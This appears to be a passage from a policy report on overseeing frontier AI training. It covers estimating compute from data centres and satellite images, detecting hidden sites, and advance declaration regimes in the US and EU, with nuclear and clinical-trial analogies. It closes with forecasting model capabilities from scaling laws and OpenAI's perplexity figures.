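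With Epoch's November figures, 8-bit arithmetic and the same 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 13 days on all the chips at Colossus 2 and about six months at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Comparisons like this are probably the best use of the method, because they show which runs are too large for a given site.

### Estimates for closed models

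The same formula also works for a model after its release. Epoch AI tracks training compute in a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950. Closed models have become harder to estimate as companies disclose less. Without the number of parameters and the amount of data, an outsider can't use the 6 × N × D approximation and has to work from the hardware.

For GPT-6 Astra, the reported figure of more than 100,000 graphics processors at Abilene gives a minimum number of chips. If they were of the same generation as those at Colossus 2, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they would amount to 250,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what Epoch AI estimated for the whole Abilene site in May 2026. With 8-bit arithmetic, a duration of 30 to 180 days and utilisation of 25% to 50%, the training run would have used between 3 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even with a reported chip count,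 the highest plausible figure is 12 times the lowest, and neither includes any training that OpenAI did elsewhere. Outsiders can still estimate training compute for the closed models of 2026, but this method gives little more than the order of magnitude.

### What construction dates reveal

At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was operating 20 months later, in June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operation from the finished building and from coloured smears on the fans in the images, which suggest that the fans were turning. For the second building, a local government announced a completion filing in about late September 2026. Epoch added three months for installing the servers to estimate that operation would start in late December. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* also warns of a delay between a data centre being ready and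 its chips being ready.

Builders can also be much faster. The company converted a former Electrolux factory into Colossus 1, which according to Epoch AI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, just over four months after the first visible work. Reaching 1 GW takes longer. Among the sites Epoch AI followed in 2025, the known or projected time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from one year to 3.6 years.

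Company announcements are a less reliable guide to a data centre's construction progress than images of the site. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image from 3 April showing unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The site's opening date also moved, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

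In January 2026 Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reports that Epoch AI could find only 350 MW of cooling, about a third of what the claim required. Epoch's forecast had also been too optimistic. In November 2025 it expected the site to pass 1 GW in February, but it changed this to May after the January images. By mid-June, Epoch saw enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power, which implies more than 1 GW for the whole facility. Epoch's forecast for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was more accurate. It expected the first phase to start in March 2026, and its later data show no capacity there in late January and 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April.

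An observer can use these dates to work out the earliest time a run could start at a new site. The dates provide no warning of a run that fits into existing buildings, so construction is most informative about runs larger than any the developer could do before. Epoch AI's projections mostly reach two or three years ahead. In June 2026, the organisation expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, more than three times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026.

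### Why capacity is not a plan

A data centre can train one large model, run thousands of small experiments or answer users' questions. Its fans run in each case, so observers can't use a photograph of the roof to distinguish training from ordinary use. An observer with access to the site or its meters could learn more about the work in progress. Epoch AI puts the average power use of these sites at 60% to 80% of capacity, so even a busy site leaves some capacity idle.

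The owner of the chips may not be the developer either. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI, so counting those chips towards Musk's next model after that would have been a mistake. Other sites have several users, and contracts often keep the split of capacity between them secret. Some sites also do a lot of ordinary computing. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than 1 GW of capacity, of which about 500 MW is for AI.

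In these cases, a site's capacity overestimates the size of the next run there. It can also underestimate it, since a developer may spread one run over several buildings or campuses. Training across sites may become more common as runs grow. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a forecast that training a single leading model could need more than 4 GW by 2030, about four times the IT power of New Carlisle. An upper limit on the size of a developer's run therefore has to include every site it owns or rents, and many of those may be in the half of the world's capacity that Epoch hasn't mapped.

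A developer can also change its training plans without changing its data centres. When OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold in August 2026, the chips and cooling equipment presumably stayed where they were, and outsiders learned of the decision because OpenAI announced it.

### Finding hidden sites

Epoch mostly studies companies that make little effort to hide their data centres, and many advertise them. Its coverage of 45% therefore does not show how likely it is that a site would be found if its owner wanted to conceal it. The other 55% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

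*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a harder case, in which a well-resourced government breaks a treaty that limits training. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, and developers are getting better at making many data centres work as one. A site with 5,000 chips could contribute to a forbidden run, and twenty such sites would hold the 100,000 chips of the illustrative run. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, each site would need about 11 MW, well below the 50 to 100 MW at which the Federation of American Scientists starts to count a data centre as "hyperscale". Data centres below that threshold can sit in existing buildings, without the usual visible signs.

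Their argument also implies that today's successes are limited evidence of how well monitoring would work under a treaty. Without restrictions, developers have good reason to put large runs in a few very large buildings. A treaty would give violators a reason to spread them out, making satellite monitoring less reliable when governments most wanted to use it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat finding hidden data centres and scattered chips as a separate task from checking known ones. They are concerned with states determined to hide their use of thousands of chips over several months. They class satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their main methods, which include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The main methods need little new technology, but their effectiveness is also unclear,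 because it depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

Infrared images might reveal an undeclared site by its heat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this possible for coarse detection. Even a correct detection would only establish that a large computing site exists, because heat and power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. According to Ansari, no published study had measured how often detection based on power use produces false alarms, and regulators would need that figure before basing decisions on this method.

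Tracking chips avoids some of these problems but requires more cooperation. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. This requires someone to tell the inspectors where the chips are and let them in.

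## Requiring developers to declare training runs in advance

An outside estimate of a planned training run can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The developer has most of the true figures in its planning documents, and a government can ask for them. A declaration is a developer's statement to an authority about a planned, current or finished activity. The European Union requires a short declaration for the largest models. The United States demanded fuller declarations in 2024 and proposed to require them regularly, but dropped the proposal before regular reporting began.

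### What a declaration could contain

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, before and during training where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did this, and to share details they couldn't publish with trusted recipients such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight items that companies could disclose before a run begins.

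| Item | What a recipient could do with it | Main reason for withholding it from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Reserve time for testing, prepare cyber defences | Competitors learn the likely release date |
| Training compute | See whether the run will pass a compute threshold | Reveals costs |
| Training data | Ask about risky content, such as biological sequences | Exposes valuable datasets, and perhaps copyright problems |
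| Expected capability and risk level | Prepare before the model exists | Reveals the next product's performance |
| Plan for monitoring during training | Judge whether staff would notice a surprise | May expose weak points |
| Location, owner, energy source and computing power of each cluster | Connect the run to a site and a responsible company | Helps attackers and competitors |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Offer help where it is weak | Shows attackers where it is weak |
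| Evaluators, their resources and their time | Check later whether the promised tests took place | Little, in Belfield's view |

Belfield argues mainly that declaring training runs in advance would give institutions time to prepare. Until recently, a government first heard of a powerful new model when the company announced it in a blog post. With a few months' notice, a testing institute could have staff free on the day training ends, and schools or retraining services could start planning.

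The last item is useful even before testing begins. A company that planned to use no outside evaluators, or to give them only a week, would have to explain why while it could still change the plan. The EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act that several developers have signed, has since provided a standard for comparison. It recommends that evaluators have access to a model for at least 20 business days before release, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide written for METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

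### Checking the items against each other

A developer's declared dates, compute, data and expected capability should be consistent with each other, because researchers have found fairly regular relationships between them, known as scaling laws. Belfield suggests placing more confidence in declarations that are consistent and asking further questions about those that aren't.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, lasting 90 days, on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Those chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the declaration implies a utilisation of 40%, which is plausible. If the developer had declared 10²⁵ FLOP for the same chips and dates, the implied utilisation would be 1.3%, and an official would want to know what else the chips were doing.

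The amount of data provides another check. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a developer gets the most out of a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens of data for each parameter. Putting D = 20 × N into the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

N ≈ √(C / 120)

For the declared run, that means about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. If the declaration listed only three trillion tokens, the model would need 17 trillion parameters to use up the compute, a strange choice for so little data. Several passes over the same data, or a large share of compute reserved for reinforcement learning, could innocently explain the mismatch. But the official would have a specific question to ask, which outside estimates usually don't provide.

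These checks catch mistakes and careless lies better than careful lies. The developer supplies all the numbers, so it could divide its compute, chips and data by suitable amounts and produce a false declaration that was consistent. The location is harder to fake, because the official can compare the declared cluster with cooling equipment in satellite images and with chip purchases. Evaluators can also confirm that the company has hired them. But none of this proves that the declared run is the one taking place, which requires technical checks on the chips or inside the data centre.

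### Trade secrets, security and burden

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep most of the list private. A competitor that knew the dates could bring its own release forward, and one that knew the compute could estimate costs. Datasets may be the most sensitive item, since a company gains an advantage from data that its competitors don't know about. Critics suspect that companies also want to avoid providing evidence for copyright lawsuits.

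Belfield replies that the Seoul commitments allow for this. Companies can give the public a limited version and the government a full one, and an item belongs in the public version if publishing it would do enough good to justify the commercial damage. He also thinks that disclosure to the public or to a government should raise no antitrust problem, unlike a private exchange within a select group of competitors. This is a reasonable defence of confidential declarations, but it is less conclusive about public ones, because Belfield says only that someone must weigh the costs and benefits of publishing dates, compute, data and expected capability.

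He divides security information in a similar way. A company could tell the public that its protections are good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached. He argues that keeping a cluster's location secret is becoming pointless because clusters are now so large, and that a one-gigawatt cluster would make economic sense only for frontier training, so its purpose would be obvious. The second claim looks doubtful, since many large sites have several users and purposes.

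Confidential filing carries its own security risk, because a single office would hold the dates, locations and security arrangements of every frontier training run in the country. That would make it an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. American officials called such information "extremely sensitive" in their 2024 proposal and asked the public for advice on storing it.

The burden on developers seems to be the weakest objection. Belfield points out that a company must already know when, where and how it will carry out such an expensive run, and that writing this down would take a small fraction of the run's cost and time. The American officials estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the work. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Updating declarations would add to this, since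 developers keep changing their plans until a late stage. Forecasting capability also takes more judgement than giving a date.

Recent events suggest that a developer may distrust the government that receives its declaration, an objection Belfield doesn't consider. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, four months after the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Keeping declarations confidential would not stop an official from using advance notice of a run to pressure its developer. Preventing that would require limits on what officials may do with a declaration, and courts that enforce those limits.

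### The American proposal of 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent these companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have turned the survey into regular reporting.

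Any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have triggered a report. So would acquiring or building a computing cluster with network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a peak of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. About 50,000 H100 chips reach that peak with 8-bit arithmetic, and at 40% utilisation they would take 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Models trained mainly on biological sequences would have had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations and a separate survey. BIS thought zero to 15 companies exceeded the main thresholds.

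The procedure had several steps:

- By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, the company would email BIS to say what it planned to do in the next six months.
- BIS would reply with questions about the planned training, security, ownership of the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. The company would have 30 days to answer.
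- If a filing was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. For follow-up questions, it would have seven days.
- A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

How much warning BIS received would have depended on when the company decided to start a run. If a company planned in March to start a run on 1 October, BIS would have heard by 15 April, five and a half months ahead. But if the company decided on 16 April and started the same day, its next report would have been due on 15 July, when the 90-day run in the example would have been finishing. A company is unlikely to start that quickly if the run needs a new data centre, but it is quite possible if the run uses chips the company already has.

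The proposal would only have let BIS gather information, not delay a training run. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS therefore justified the reports partly by the military's need for reliable models, and said the reports could show whether the government should stimulate development. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities that adversaries might use.

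President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the legal database AGORA now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. BIS had not finalized the rule by then, so the quarterly reports never began. The power to collect the information came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try again without a new law, as long as Congress keeps that Act in force. The January 2024 survey did take place, but the answers are confidential, so the public can't judge how complete or accurate they were.

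### The two-week notice in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale risk to society, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its developer then has extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it and report serious incidents. Kodama and Chen note that these duties apply to models deployed in the EU unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

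Article 52 of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". These two starting points produce very different deadlines. The table uses the earlier example of a 90-day run at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and assumes that managers approve the run 60 days before it starts.

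| Event | Day | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Managers approve the run | −60 | 0 |
| Notice due if the clock starts at approval | −46 | 0 |
| Training starts | 0 | 0 |
| Run passes 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 | 10²⁵ |
| Notice due if the clock starts at the crossing | 16.9 | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Run passes 10²⁶ FLOP | 28.9 | 10²⁶ |
| Training ends | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The run passes the threshold after 10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. If the two weeks started only then, the developer could wait to declare the run until it had used nearly six times the threshold. Counting from approval instead makes the deadline 63 days earlier, more than six weeks before training starts. On faster hardware, the later deadline would be almost useless. With 250,000 H100-equivalents, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, a run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours and could reach 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times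 the threshold, by the end of the two weeks.

The Act's wording favours the earlier date. Its preamble explains that developers plan large runs and reserve computing power in advance, so they can know before training is complete that a model will pass the threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total computation before a large pre-training run begins. Frontier developers plan runs that exceed the threshold many times over, so they would find it hard to claim that they did not foresee crossing it.

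Proving when a company knew is harder. It could have known when it ordered the chips, when managers approved the budget or when engineers settled the final design, and these dates may be months apart. A law that named one of these events would be easier to enforce. If it named an early one, developers would file more notices about runs they later change, postpone or cancel. OpenAI's paused run in August 2026 could have been one of these.

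The notice also contains much less than Belfield's list. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, mostly its compute. Because the Act's condition applies to a model's total compute, a developer that has given notice of a model during pre-training would probably not have to give notice again before a large reinforcement-learning run on it. The American proposal would have required a report of any such run above 10²⁶ operations.

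The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the notices or the dates it received them, so outsiders cannot directly count how many developers gave notice before training. OpenAI's training summary for Astra fulfils a different duty. It is also debatable whether the duties apply to models that a developer keeps for its own research, because the Act excludes some research from its scope.

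### What American law requires in late 2026

California and New York have the best-known state laws on frontier models, and neither requires notice of a planned training run. California's SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, but the developer doesn't have to tell anyone that it has started. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks but is otherwise similar, according to Kodama and Chen.

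President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". The order directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers submit models for evaluation. If the government finds a model's cyber abilities advanced enough, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. The order expressly rules out requiring a licence or clearance to develop a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

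| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Trigger | Notice of a planned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of 2024 | Never took effect | Run above 10²⁶ operations, or a large cluster | Every quarter, up to six months ahead |
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in total | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer has started a model of at least 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
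| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Similar to California's | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Advanced cyber abilities | None; the government receives a working model |

Testing a working model for thirty days can reveal far more about its abilities than any advance declaration, but by then the developer has finished most of the training.

An export rule that BIS released in November 2026 comes closer to monitoring computing before training. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other places, access to more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres must therefore know who their customers are. The licence requirement depends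 on who gets access and how much, and it applies whether the customer wants to train a model or run an existing one.

Congress has not passed a general law on AI. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would require tests, independent evaluation and strong security, and would let the government block a dangerous model with a judge's approval. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have released another draft that includes safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The provisions reported in the press for these drafts mostly concern existing models.

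### Quarterly reports on automated research

A government can't learn from a notice about one training run how soon the next will follow. If AI agents take over much of a developer's research, the time between model generations may shrink. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes regular reports on this change. ARI's list of publications dates the plan 10 August 2026.

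The plan covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It is modeled on the reports that American companies file for investors. Every quarter, a developer would tell the government how far it had automated its AI research. If something important changed between reports, the developer would have to report the change within four business days of discovering it.

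ARI wants the reports to rely on quantities that an auditor can check, mainly the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Developers could supplement these with their own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours the agents replaced. They would also have to report how much of the agents' work people examine. For example, if agents made 10,000 changes to a company's code in a week and staff read 500 of them, the review rate would be 5%. The government would also consider whether staff had the time and information to understand what they read, and whether they could intervene before the company used the result.

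The share of computing power used by agents is a sensible starting point because data centres can log it. But it could mislead, because one agent might use very little computing power to think of an experiment that changes a programme's direction, while thousands of others use a great deal on routine tests. A rising share would show that agents were doing more, but give little indication of whether they were doing the important part.

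Most of each filing would stay confidential and be exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual report that combines the companies' figures. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements but not for a truthful disclosure alone, and they could correct honest mistakes. ARI would also require the government to go to court within 72 hours to keep any emergency order against a developer in force. These limits partly address the worry about hostile officials, although an official could still do a lot of damage in 72 hours.

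Belfield's list describes a particular training run before it starts, while ARI's reports would describe how a company works, mostly after the fact. A government that wanted warning about both training runs and company practices would need both kinds of disclosure, but for now it gets neither from American developers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the ARI framework was still only a proposal in late October.

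### How declarations have worked in nuclear research

States have declared nuclear research to international inspectors for decades. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered that they had missed a secret weapons programme Iraq had been running alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol with much broader rules, which states can accept voluntarily.

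A state that accepts the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol must describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material. It must also outline its plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research. Theoretical and basic scientific research is exempt. Inspectors can check the declarations by visiting sites, usually with 24 hours' notice, and taking samples.

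South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, in connection with its first declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They produced only about 200 milligrams, but some of it was enriched to 77%, not far below the level usual for weapons. The government said it had not known about the experiments. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

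The disclosure is evidence that a duty to declare can expose secret research. However, it came four years late, and South Korea should have reported the experiments under its older safeguards agreement because they used nuclear material. South Korea had also refused earlier requests from inspectors to visit its laser facilities. The prospect of inspection probably prompted the 2004 disclosure as much as the new duty to declare did. Inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium years later by wiping surfaces, but a training run leaves no comparable residue if the developer deletes the logs and checkpoints.

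States can also withdraw their cooperation. Iran began applying the protocol in 2003 without ratifying it, and stopped in 2006. Admissions like South Korea's can't show how often states comply, because nobody can count the experiments that remain secret.

### How well researchers register clinical trials

Medicine has better statistics, because researchers publish many of the trials they failed to register. Registration records a trial's plan before anyone knows the result, so that researchers can't hide a disappointing trial or change the question afterwards. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would soon refuse to publish trials not registered before the first patient joined, with a grace period for trials already under way. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

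Many researchers still registered clinical trials late, vaguely or not at all. Mathieu and colleagues checked 323 trials published in 2008 in three medical specialities. Researchers had registered only 147 of them (46%) before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. In 31% of those 147, the published main outcome differed from the registered one.

Since 2007, American law has required researchers to register many drug and device trials, but it allows them up to 21 days after the first patient has joined. Like the EU's two weeks, this lets the activity start before the notice arrives. The law also requires researchers to post results, normally within a year of the trial's completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The authorities could have imposed fines of more than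 $10,000 a day, but they had not collected any.

Still, registration seems to do some good. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit from the treatment. From 2000 onwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Treatments and trial methods also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference. But the result supports Belfield's idea of declaring expected capability before training, because a developer that had named a risk level in advance would find it harder to redefine that level after the model passed it.

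Frontier developers are much easier to supervise than the thousands of institutions that run clinical trials. An authority would have 15 or fewer companies to follow and could contact each one on the day its declaration was due. It would still need a penalty that companies took seriously, as researchers did when journals threatened to reject their papers. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market, but this would do little to deter a developer that intends to use the model only internally.

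## Predicting what a planned model will be able to do

Belfield's list of items to declare includes the expected capability of the planned model. Nobody can measure that in advance, so a developer has to infer it from the rest of the plan, chiefly the amount of compute and data. From these it can predict the model's error on unseen text fairly well. It can then try to predict the model's abilities from that error, but this often fails. OpenAI admits that it did not foresee at what level of error some of its models' most important abilities would appear.

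### From compute and data to prediction error

Scaling laws are formulas that describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more compute, parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early ones in 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the log-perplexity, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the error added by having a limited number of parameters and limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

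The table applies the formula to the run in the earlier example declaration, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens, and to a smaller model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

| | Smaller model | Planned model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Extra error from limited size | 0.074 | 0.029 |
| Extra error from limited data | 0.094 | 0.068 |
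| Predicted log-perplexity | 1.858 | 1.787 |

Using 51 times as much compute lowers the error by about 0.07, or 4%. Someone who knew both numbers exactly still could not tell from them whether the larger model could find security flaws.

The constants depend on the text, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the training method and the statistical method used to estimate them. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-estimated them in 2024 from data they reconstructed from one of DeepMind's charts. Their constants give the planned model an error of 1.87 instead of 1.79, a difference larger than the entire gain from 51 times as much compute.

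A developer can predict much more accurately by fitting the scaling law to its own small runs. Shortly after it began training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company's 2023 technical report describes the prediction as highly accurate. Outsiders can't repeat this because they don't have the small runs.

They also have to guess how good the training data are. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public datasets of different years between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing errors on one fixed text would have been misleading when the training data differed. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute,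 and the improvement in models to using 3.7 times as much. Together the improvements were equivalent to about 44 times as much compute, and a declaration that gave only the FLOP would include none of this. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and their largest runs used about a thirty-millionth of the compute in the planned run above.

### From prediction error to abilities

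A model's error rate can fall smoothly while its success rate on a whole task jumps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task about 1% of the time, if mistakes are independent. At 90% per step it will succeed 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparently sudden abilities result from all-or-nothing scoring. If so, a developer could predict an ability by scoring the individual steps. But the developer would have to know what the steps are, which is difficult for a mathematical proof nobody has written or a cyberattack nobody has carried out.

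*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia et al., 2025) tested whether small models can be used to predict a larger model's accuracy on a task. Bhagia and colleagues trained a set of small models using 1% of the compute of two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used the small models to predict each target's error on a task, then used that error to predict its accuracy. The predictions were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks, and were off by an average of 6.9 points on four other tasks.

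*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined earlier experiments on 46 tasks to see how often performance improved predictably as error fell. It did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, jumped abruptly or was too erratic to extrapolate. Measuring the error on a different text could also change the apparent trend. The share of predictable tasks might be higher among frontier models, because the models studied had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and models that small often just guess on hard tasks. But forecasts of a frontier run also have to extrapolate from smaller models.

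OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's performance on 23 programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. But on a test called hindsight neglect, which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models had been getting worse as they grew. Extrapolating that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

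### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI's disclosure of November 2026 is the best public case for studying this link at the frontier because it reports the same measure for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. The table also shows the value at which mathematical breakthroughs began and the range where OpenAI expects the next surprises. The second column gives e^−L, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

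| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Model | Abilities OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A 2026 model | New results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Future models | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, Pachocki says the groundbreaking results started once the company upgraded to the model at about 0.76. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

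The table was therefore compiled after the abilities appeared, and it lists each one once. Zvi objects that almost everything about these models improves over time, so a correlation with falling perplexity is weak evidence that the fall caused the jump in mathematics. To test the idea, OpenAI would have to name an ability, a value and a date in advance, and report the result even if the ability did not appear.

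The date of the next threshold is also hard to forecast. Getting from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 would take five or six months at the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for the months since February 2026, but about three years at the earlier rate.

Which rate to use depends on why the acceleration happened. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks it happened because OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, part of the fast progress is catching up, and progress may slow once OpenAI has used the backlog. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration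 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. But he also thinks AI-driven research could produce many fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, in which case even the faster rate would underestimate progress.

### Reasoning training from 2023 to 2025

Perplexity would have been a poor guide to capability between 2023 and late 2025, since GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 but had about the same perplexity. Zvi also reports similar perplexity for GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people in early 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026.

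The missing factor was mostly post-training. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token without first writing out intermediate steps. Training it to use such steps well can greatly improve its answers without lowering its error on the test. Pachocki lists this among perplexity's weaknesses, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*.

Progress on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, sped up much less than the fall in OpenAI's perplexity. o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 that December, a rise of about 12 points a year. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.2 Pro. The index therefore rose about a third faster over the second period, while perplexity fell seven times as fast. The comparison is rough because the index's units are arbitrary and developers also changed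 their post-training in 2026.

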